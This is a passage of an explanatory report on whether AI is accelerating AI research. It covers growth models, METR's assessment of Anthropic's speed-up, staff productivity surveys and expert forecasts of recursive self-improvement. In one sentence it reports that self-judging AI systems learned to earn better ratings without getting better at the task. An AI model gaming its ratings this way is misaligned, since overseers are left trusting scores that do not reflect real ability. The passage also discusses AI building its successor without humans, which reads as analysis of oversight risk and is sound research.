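Agents are far ahead at first, but they run out of apples they can reach, and people overtake them. The best plan is to spend the first 2.2 units on agents and everything after that on people. From then on, each unit spent on people removes the same percentage of the remaining apples as it would have without agents, so the agents produce a single jump in progress but no lasting increase in its pace.

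In this model, if one run of an agent is worth a week of a person's work, two runs are worth less than two weeks, because the first run has already found the easiest improvements. Cunningham and Shetty put the value of an agent's search in March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one passage and around a month in another, so the estimate is rough. In the NanoGPT contest, two improvements from AI systems cut training time by about 1.2 and 0.9 per cent, far less than the 21 per cent from Muon. In a later METR experiment on the same program, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars.

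A taller robot can pick apples that the last one could not reach, so each new generation of AI would bring another jump. If developers release models often enough, the jumps will look like steady progress. They could also become self-sustaining, because some of the apples are improvements to AI that make the next robot taller. Suppose the apples on the first metre of the tree make the next robot half a metre taller, and the apples on that half-metre make its successor a quarter of a metre taller. If this pattern continues, the robots will never reach above two metres. If every metre of apples added 1.2 metres instead, each generation would gain more height than the last until the robots reached the top.

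The outcome therefore depends on how many easy improvements remain and how much each one adds to an agent's ability. Cunningham and Shetty have no measurements of either, and call this version of their model "just a proof of concept". Their model also leaves out some ways people and agents help each other. When people find a deep new idea, such as a new type of network, they often create many small improvements for agents to find. Agents also speed up the work of the people they assist, which would make progress faster for as long as the help continued.

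### Can revenue lift the limits?

A company that runs short of computing power can buy more, and better AI brings in money to pay for it. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes these purchases in a model of the whole economy. In the model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better software helps engineers design better chips, and better chips run more software. Higher output also pays for further research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if these technological and economic feedbacks together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

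Cunningham and colleagues use this framework to write a condition for AI progress. It adds the strengths of three loops:

- **Algorithms.** More capable AI finds better algorithms, which make AI more capable.
- **Training.** More capable AI raises revenue, which buys training hardware and data, which make AI more capable.
- **Research hardware.** More capable AI raises revenue, which buys hardware for experiments and AI researchers. These find better algorithms, which make AI more capable.

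Progress accelerates if the total exceeds 1. For example, suppose β is 0.8 and capability rises in proportion to both algorithmic efficiency and training hardware. One per cent more capability speeds up the discovery of algorithms by 0.4 per cent, and 1 per cent more research hardware speeds it up by 0.5 per cent. The total then depends on how strongly capability affects revenue.

| Rise in revenue from 1% more capability | Algorithms | Training | Research hardware | Total |
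|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.3% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| 0.4% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 1.15 |

In the bottom row, the algorithm loop is only half as strong as it would need to be to accelerate progress on its own, but progress still accelerates. The condition assumes that investment in hardware and data rises in proportion to revenue. At present, investors fund most of AI companies' spending, so that spending depends on what investors expect AI to earn as well as on what it already earns.

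Davidson and colleagues estimated how much automation across the economy would be needed for explosive growth. They used labour's share of income, estimates of how quickly research returns diminish in each sector, and the share of tasks that AI performs. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the research, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues put the threshold at 13 per cent of tasks if AI automates every sector equally. Automating 8 per cent would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods, because research on chips has had unusually high returns.

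The 13 per cent threshold is so low partly because the calculation sets σ at 1, which means that AI workers can always partly make up for a shortage of human ones. If AI does 13 per cent of the work and AI labour rises a thousandfold, total output rises about 2.5-fold when σ is 1. When σ is 0.5, output can never rise by more than 15 per cent, however much AI labour is added. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this and say such bottlenecks are important, but they also show that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. The 13 per cent threshold therefore applies to an economy without serious bottlenecks, and the true one could be much higher.

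If the feedback is only just strong enough to cross the threshold for an explosion, output may still take many decades to become infinite in the model. In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, this happens within six years if AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors. This simulation also leaves out bottlenecks.

Economic loops are slower than the algorithm loop because every round involves physical construction. A company that earns more money has to order chips, and chip makers may have to build new factories to fill the order. Data centres also need electricity and building permission. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

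The world's stock of AI computing power has nevertheless doubled every seven months since 2022, mainly because companies have spent much more on it. That spending can't outgrow the economy for long. If it started at 1 per cent of world output and tripled every year while output barely grew, it would reach 81 per cent after four years and exceed world output in the fifth. Spending growth would have to slow before then unless AI were already raising output very quickly. Such a rise in output would be closer to the economy-wide growth that Hanson expected than to a takeoff in one laboratory.

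Forethought has published rough judgements, not measurements, of the odds that each kind of feedback could by itself keep progress accelerating once AI has automated AI research. It gives about 50 per cent for better software, 65 per cent for better chip technology and 80 per cent for the production of more chips. If these are about right, chip production is the feedback most likely to sustain an acceleration, but it is delayed by the time needed to build factories.

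## How much does AI already speed up AI research?

How strongly AI feeds back into AI research depends on how much extra research progress better AI causes. METR came closest to measuring this when it studied Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI. Most other evidence is less direct. AI companies report how much code AI writes and how much computing power it uses, their staff estimate how much more they get done, and researchers test models on small pieces of AI research. All of these measures can rise a lot while research progress rises only a little.

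### Counting code and computing power

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the lines of code added to its shared codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

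Most of the code must be code that engineers wouldn't otherwise have written. If an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and merges 800 now, at most 100 of them replace lines the engineer would have written anyway. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But Anthropic cites the fixes as work that wouldn't have happened without AI, so they were probably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's usual work.

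Anthropic also publishes an automation index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The estimate rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The index doesn't measure how much faster the research went. If Claude took over 26 per cent of a fixed amount of work and people spent the time they saved on the rest, the company would get about 35 per cent more done.

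OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1 per cent or less. Willison (2026) reproduces a later OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. He guesses that the last jump came when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. Spending on this scale suggests that OpenAI finds the agents valuable, but it doesn't measure how much they add to research output.

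### How can code grow so much faster than research?

Thomas Kwa, of METR, tried to work out what eight times as much code implies about the productivity of Anthropic's researchers, though he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. The discussion of his post includes a limit on the gains from faster coding. If researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else, and each result takes a fixed amount of both kinds of work, then instant coding could at most double the number of results, and therefore the amount of code.

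An eightfold rise therefore means at least one of these assumptions is wrong. Research could be going much faster if AI has also sped up the other half of the work, or at most twice as fast if each result now involves at least four times as much code.

Anthropic says its staff use Claude to investigate failed training runs and choose next steps, as well as to write code. They also use it to build exploratory tools and do cleanup they had put off for years. It also says that people have become slow to review all the new code, and that staff have more ideas than the company can pursue.

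Testing more ideas also brings diminishing returns. Suppose a laboratory used to test its ten most promising ideas each month, and three worked. AI now lets it write the code for 80 tests a month. If only 3 per cent of the other 70 ideas work, they add about two successes, so eight times as much code produces 1.7 times as many successful ideas. This assumes the laboratory has enough computing power to run all 80 tests.

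### What staff report and what a trial found

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have done anyway, so it should exclude extra work like the 800 fixes. Anthropic still thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. In METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, respondents reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The two surveys covered different people and tools, so the gap doesn't show that either group was wrong.

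Later reports from Anthropic's staff are much higher. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that employees using the company's most capable internal model felt about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The figure comes from interviews and informal Slack polls. It is also an average, which a few very high answers can raise a lot, while the March figure was a median. If five people answer 2, 2, 4, 12 and 40, the median is 4 and the average is 12.

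METR (2026) criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions, and framing that could have influenced the answers. In earlier research, METR had found that people struggle to judge how much AI helps them.

That earlier research includes a randomised trial from the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source software they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took 119 minutes but seemed to take about 80, which means they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same error in March 2026, a true gain of 2.7 times would have felt like a gain of four times.

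We can't simply apply this correction to later surveys, because the models have improved so much. METR began a second trial in August 2025. With AI, developers from the first trial now took about 18 per cent less time and new recruits about 4 per cent less, although both uncertainty ranges included no effect. Many developers had become unwilling to do some tasks without AI, so the trial probably missed tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR concluded that AI was likely speeding developers up more than it had a year before, but that the trial could no longer measure by how much.

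The trials also measured how quickly people wrote software, which is only part of research. A researcher who programs twice as fast might still spend weeks testing an idea that doesn't work.

### How well can models do AI research?

Models do best when someone else has set a goal and a computer can check the result. On Anthropic's task of speeding up training code, Mythos Preview averaged about a 52-fold gain, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold one. Cunningham and colleagues cite system cards (reports that companies publish with new models) that show a similar pattern. The models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but they solved few complex debugging problems.

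Chen and colleagues surveyed research on AI self-improvement and found the strongest results where answers could be checked reliably, as in mathematics and programming. Systems that had to judge their own work often learned to get better ratings without getting better at the task.

Anthropic also had its agents study a more open-ended question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, which cost about $18,000. People chose the problem and the scoring method, but the agents designed all the experiments. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, so the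 score is too high as a measure of the useful knowledge gained.

Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice, showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A copy of Claude that could see how the session ended judged which choice was better. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, did better than the researcher 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. But the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time in 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice.

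Independent tests have been less favourable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample. In September the writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* that OpenAI's models had made little progress on real research tasks. If he is right, fast improvement on tests may have added little to real research.

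### When AI improves its own training

A few AI systems have already improved the process that trains AI. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its system AlphaEvolve had sped up one of the calculations used to train Gemini, Google's family of models, by 23 per cent. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent, which implies that the calculation took up only about 5 per cent of that time and that no speedup to it could have saved more than that.

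A 1 per cent saving can still be worth a lot of money when training is expensive. But if algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it rises by 1 per cent roughly every three days. AlphaEvolve's improvement therefore added about three days of ordinary progress. To double that pace, AI would have to find an extra improvement of this size about every three days.

The two improvements that AI systems contributed to the NanoGPT contest were also modest, together cutting training time by about 2 per cent. It would take about 160 such pairs of improvements to match the contest's 32-fold gain.

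These cases show that AI can improve AI training, though each gain was small by itself. They don't show how often AI companies now find such improvements with AI's help, because the companies keep most of them secret.

### How fast are Anthropic's models improving?

METR avoided some of these problems by measuring the pace of progress directly. Anthropic gave METR's researchers benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and staffing, and interviews with about 15 employees. METR took no payment, though it received free use of Anthropic's models.

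The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR compared the score's growth rate since October 2025 with its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. The table gives the results as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
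|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

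The estimate also depends on models that outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that capability jumped once, with Mythos, and then kept growing at the old rate. The scores of three newer internal models make a lasting acceleration much more likely. The system card for Opus 5.5, six weeks earlier, had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

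The index is based on tests with clear answers, so it may overweight the kinds of task that AI research has sped up most. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how far the findings apply to more complex work. METR limited its conclusion to "well-specified tasks" for this reason.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but that METR did not think these factors could explain why it had lasted. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

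If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, progress without AI's extra help would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would then have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. With the figure of 1.4 for all developers and the same 80 per cent, the factor would be only about 1.3. Both calculations leave out any help AI was already giving before October 2025, so they may understate its total effect.

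Readers can't check the 80 per cent, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removal in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that it makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster too. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI was speeding up research, but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's own researchers disagreed about some of the findings.

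Anthropic had given a lower estimate in August. Its public risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less certain private version. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

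Anthropic's safety policy requires extra precautions once the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had already crossed this threshold in July.

Anthropic then changed its position in documents filed for its sale of shares. On 2 November it said that it might soon reach the threshold. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report, also quotes the company's admission that it had failed to notice an earlier large speed-up in time. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that on 10 November Anthropic said the threshold should count as reached. The policy also covers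 acceleration that the company only expects, so this statement is not a new measurement of a twofold gain. But Anthropic's August statement is no longer good evidence against one.

### How much faster would researchers have to work?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

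Progress in capability comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more training hardware. Let g be the growth rate that algorithms contributed before the acceleration and h the growth rate that hardware contributed. If hardware keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve x times as fast to double the total:

x × g + h = 2 × (g + h)

x = 2 + h/g

If algorithms and hardware contributed equally before, x is 3, and if hardware contributed half as much, x is 2.5. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

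Better algorithms require experiments as well as researchers' work. If the two are equally important and computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, making progress two to three times faster requires 4 to 9 times as much work from researchers. Faster progress also uses up easy discoveries sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to sustain the new pace. Cotra therefore suggests that AI may now speed up researchers about tenfold, meaning that each researcher does ten days of work in one. This is more useful than adding nine colleagues, because a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much done.

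This is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, but the calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. The table assumes that algorithms and hardware contributed equally before the acceleration, that AI caused all of the acceleration, and that ideas have not yet become harder to find.

| Overall pace of progress | Pace of algorithmic progress | Researchers' speed-up, if they count for half of research effort | Researchers' speed-up, if they count for a third |
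|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3 times | 6 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times | 27 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times | 125 times |

Staff account for about a third of research spending in the figures Tadepalli used. With that share, doubling the pace would require researchers to work 27 times as fast, more than twice the speedup they report. Their reports would then be too low, even though people usually overestimate how much AI helps them. A smaller acceleration would remove this conflict, as would AI that makes better use of experimental hardware, for example by speeding up training code or catching errors before an experiment runs. The laboratory could then run more experiments on the same chips, so less of the acceleration would have to come from faster researchers.

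## Is AI's contribution now strong enough to sustain itself?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback from AI to AI research was a little over half as strong as self-sustaining acceleration requires. In October, Tadepalli estimated where recent trends would lead if hardware stopped growing, but the result was too close to that threshold for him to tell which side we are on. Both results depend on a few uncertain numbers, and changing one of them can reverse either.

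### How much must each new model add?

In the condition that Cunningham and colleagues use, acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities exceeds 1: the returns to research, r; the effect of more capable AI on research effort; and the effect of more efficient algorithms on capability. They had rough estimates for r and for the effect of algorithms on capability, so they worked out how large the effect on research effort would have to be.

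They set r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency, staff and experimental hardware had all been growing about threefold a year. For capability they used the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across models, multiplying training compute by 2.7, which is one unit on a natural logarithmic scale, goes with about 6.5 more points on the index. They assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power, so tripling efficiency should add about 7 points. If u is the proportional rise in research effort that comes with one more point, the condition is

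1 × u × 6.5 > 1

u > 1/6.5, or about 0.15

Each point therefore has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues started from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent. Nobody had good evidence then that AI sped up engineers at all, and a trial that METR (2026) describes found that it slowed experienced developers down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by spring 2026 Anthropic's research staff were reporting a fourfold gain in output. A rise of 9 per cent, repeated 16 times, makes a fourfold gain:

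1.09^16 ≈ 4

On a logarithmic scale, the gain is 0.087 per point, and 0.087 × 6.5 gives a loop strength of about 0.56. Research effort would have had to rise nearly 12-fold over those 16 points to reach the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It comes from people judging their own productivity, which they tend to overestimate. It also measures only the productivity of staff, who are one input to research among several. If staff account for a third of research effort and the other inputs stay the same, a fourfold gain in their productivity raises research effort only 1.6-fold. That is about 3 per cent a point, which lowers the strength of the loop to 0.19. The fourfold figure is also for Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points measure the lead of Opus 4.8. If Mythos scores higher than Opus 4.8, the gain per point is smaller still.

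Staff later reported feeling 12 times as productive with a newer internal model. This appears just enough to reach the threshold, although that model presumably scores more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the figure again measures people's productivity rather than total research effort.

However, 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the effect of each point is probably rising. An early model that could only finish a line of code saved researchers little time, while a later one that can run an experiment overnight saves them much more. Nobody has measured how the fourfold gain was spread over the period, but if the last eight of the sixteen points produced all of it, the recent rate would be 19 per cent a point, which is above the threshold.

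The paper also contains the parts of a second estimate, which doesn't rely on asking people how productive they feel. Older research on the trade-off between training a better model and running a model for longer implies that one index point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies. Multiplying that percentage by AI labour's share of research spending gives the gain in research effort. If that share were 10 per cent, one point would add 1.5 to 3 per cent, about the same as the corrected survey figure. For one point to add 15 per cent, the share would have to be about half if a point is worth 30 per cent more copies. If a point is worth only 15 per cent more, even a share of 100 per cent would fall just short. AI companies don't publish this share. The trade-off estimate is also out of date and combines two studies of different tasks and models.

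### Two conditions that both have to hold

In Tadepalli's model, research accelerates in the long run only if efficiency and capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) both improve fast enough. The table applies his formula to a laboratory whose human staff produce 1 unit of research without AI. The table measures AI labour by the number of researchers the AI could replace on the tasks it can do, and uses his central value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution, σ.

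| AI labour compared with human staff | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | 207 | 959 |

When AI can do half the tasks, raising AI labour from 10 to 1,000 times the human staff lifts output only from 4.3 to 5.8, because people still have to do the other half. When AI labour is only ten times the staff, raising AI's share of tasks from 90 to 99 per cent adds nothing, because the same AI labour is spread over more tasks. Output keeps growing quickly only if the laboratory increases AI labour and AI's share of tasks together.

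Tadepalli estimated efficiency growth as a weighted average of four estimates. He gave half the weight to the fall in computing power needed to run openly available models at a fixed standard. He divided the rest equally among progress in pretraining, progress in image recognition, and the small part of pretraining progress that doesn't depend on larger models. The average is a continuously compounded rate of 0.92, or about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff grew at a rate of 0.86, or about 2.4-fold a year. The return on efficiency is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

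Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a list of all AI research tasks and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli used the length of tasks instead:

1. He ordered tasks by how long a skilled person needs for each.
2. He assumed that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. METR defines the time horizon as the length of task that a model completes half the time.
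3. He estimated how working hours divide between short and long tasks, using 96 tasks that people had completed for METR. Above four hours, the share of hours in tasks longer than T falls in proportion to T^(−1.31). Each doubling of the horizon therefore takes over 1 − 2^(−1.31), or 60 per cent, of the work that only people could do before.
4. He took the growth of the horizon from METR, which found that it had doubled every 131 days since 2023, a continuously compounded rate of 1.93 a year. Some of that growth came from larger training runs, which would stop if hardware were fixed, so he counted only the 46 per cent that another study attributes to software.

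Multiplying these numbers gives the rate at which the human-only share of work shrinks:

1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93 ≈ 1.16 a year

At that rate, a human-only share of 40 per cent would fall to about 13 per cent in a year. The return on capability is this rate divided by (1 − σ) times the growth in research staff:

1.16 / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

This looks comfortably above 1, but only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5. If Tadepalli had fitted the curve only to tasks longer than one hour, the exponent would have been 0.52 and the return about 1.4. The return would also be about 1.4 if work on one task could not make up for a shortage on another (a σ of 0). Either change alone would still meet the capability condition, but both together would reduce the return to 0.5, which would not.

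### Why 49 per cent is not a probability

To see how much the uncertainty matters, Tadepalli picked each of his six inputs at random from a range of plausible values, calculated both returns, and repeated this 200,000 times.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 | 49% |
| Only the return on capability above 1 | 37% |
| Only the return on efficiency above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

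The 95 per cent range is 0.45 to 2.52 for the return on efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for the return on capability. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of draws, so it is the more likely obstacle.

The 49 per cent is the share of input combinations that pass the test when the inputs come from ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published estimates. He warns that it is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. Different ranges would give a different share. If he had left out the estimate of progress that doesn't depend on larger models, and given its weight to the other two measures of training efficiency, his central return on efficiency would have been 1.24 instead of 1.07, and more combinations would have passed. The result is most sensitive to this input. Among the fifth of combinations with the slowest growth in efficiency, none met both conditions, compared with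 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

The 49 per cent figure also depends on the model being right. The model leaves out experimental compute, which could limit research however much AI labour there is. It also treats an AI with better research judgement than any human as only more efficient, which could understate how much such a system would help. These simplifications bias the result in opposite directions, and nobody knows which matters more.

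### Do the two results conflict?

Cunningham and colleagues measured the loop when AI labour was still a small part of research. Tadepalli's conditions describe where growth would end up after AI had taken over most of the tasks. Both could be right, because the loop's strength could rise from 0.56 to above 1 as AI's share of the work grows. Growth could also slow for some time before it accelerated, because Tadepalli's conditions apply only in the long run.

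The two papers draw on many of the same studies, so they are not independent checks on each other. Cunningham and colleagues used a growth rate for research inputs of threefold a year, and Tadepalli used 2.4-fold. If he had used threefold, his return on efficiency would have been 0.84, and the condition would have failed. If he had included experimental compute in research effort, using the figure at the top of his range, his return on efficiency would have been 0.80. His return on capability would have stayed above 2.5 in both cases.

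Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion is just as easy to reverse. The table uses four estimates of efficiency growth that they cite, and assumes throughout that research effort triples each year. The last column also assumes that each index point adds 9 per cent to research effort.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r | Gain in research effort needed per point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
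| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 |

With a tenfold yearly gain, the loop would already sustain itself, but this assumes the staff survey is accurate. If each point adds only 3 per cent, the strength is about 0.4 even in the bottom row. The evidence therefore suggests that the loop was, on average, too weak to sustain itself between early 2025 and spring 2026. It is much weaker evidence about the latest models, whose effect may be well above that average. In a note on the paper, two METR researchers who co-wrote it called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

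METR later found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but this doesn't settle the question either, because outside inputs were growing quickly. For example, the share of OpenAI's research computing power that runs coding models rose 100-fold, which can't happen again because a share can't exceed 100 per cent. If Anthropic shifted computing power to coding models in a similar way, part of its speed-up came from a change it can't repeat.

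### Could only code and mathematics accelerate?

Both calibrations rely on tests with clear answers. METR's tasks have a well-defined scope, and a computer can score them. METR rates each task on 16 features that make real work messy, such as unclear goals, and the average task has only about three of them. A model's horizon on such tasks may grow much faster than its ability to do research in which nobody knows in advance what a good result looks like.

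Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The feedback loop requires only narrow capabilities.

Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much they gain from each improvement in algorithms, and on whether that gain shrinks. Suppose the loop for algorithms has a strength of 1.2, so algorithmic progress accelerates. If each 1 per cent rise in efficiency also reduces the effect of further efficiency gains on broad capabilities by 0.3 per cent, the corresponding strength for broad capabilities is 1.2 − 0.3, or 0.9. Their growth then slows even as algorithmic progress accelerates. A shortage of real-world data, such as data on medical treatments, could have this effect.

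AI would probably speed up work that is easy to check more than work that is not. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI might solve long-standing problems in mathematics and help chemists find new materials by computer, while progress in less self-contained fields stayed slow. That would still matter a great deal to mathematicians, programmers and anyone whose computer systems need defending, but it would not be the general superiority over humans that Good had in mind.

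A narrow acceleration might broaden. A system built to score well on tests could discover a way for models to learn from very few examples, or to keep learning while people use them, and either discovery would help in almost every field. The acceleration could also be temporary, if AI can only tune existing methods and the next large gain needs a different kind of idea.

### What do researchers expect?

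Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in 2025, including 11 who worked or had worked at leading AI companies and nine academics. The interviewers had invited 182 people, some because they had published on self-improving AI and others through recommendations and professional contacts, so the group had probably thought about the subject more than most researchers have.

The interviewers described an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI, ever faster, until growth passed human comprehension and no longer needed people. They asked participants whether they expected this or doubted parts of it. Only two of the 25 clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 interviews. They mentioned limits on computing power in 11 interviews and limits on data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished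 having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Most of the group therefore accepted that the loop could exist, but many doubted that it would be strong enough to produce an explosion.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One former company researcher said that people inside the companies had watched earlier objections to AI progress prove false. Participants at the companies also said that believers tend to join these companies, and more sceptical participants pointed out that the companies have reason to exaggerate to investors. All of these explanations are plausible, and 25 interviews aren't enough to distinguish between them.

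That same summer, METR (2025) ran a pilot forecast with a more precise question. It asked for the probability that "effective compute" would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023. If effective compute had grown tenfold a year over those six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year for two years to match that.

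The median probability given for progress tripling was 20 per cent among eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting, and 8 per cent among ten "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in forecasting competitions. When the forecasters were asked to suppose that AI was already better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent, but the AI experts' barely moved, to 20.5 per cent. The typical forecaster in each group therefore still thought a tripling unlikely. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the AI experts thought a tripling more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

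These medians are only suggestive, because there were only 18 participants and their answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. The forecasts are also older than most of the evidence from inside AI companies. Effective compute includes hardware, so a spending boom could in principle meet the definition without any feedback from AI, although both groups thought hardware growth was unlikely to speed up that much.

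More recent predictions mostly concern automation. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) gave a probability of "60%+" that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, he based this mainly on trends in benchmark scores and put the chance at 30 per cent by 2027. ForkLog quotes him as saying that if it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, "we will have found some deficiency in the current technological paradigm", and people will have to invent something new. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he said he expected the trend to speed up further, if anything.

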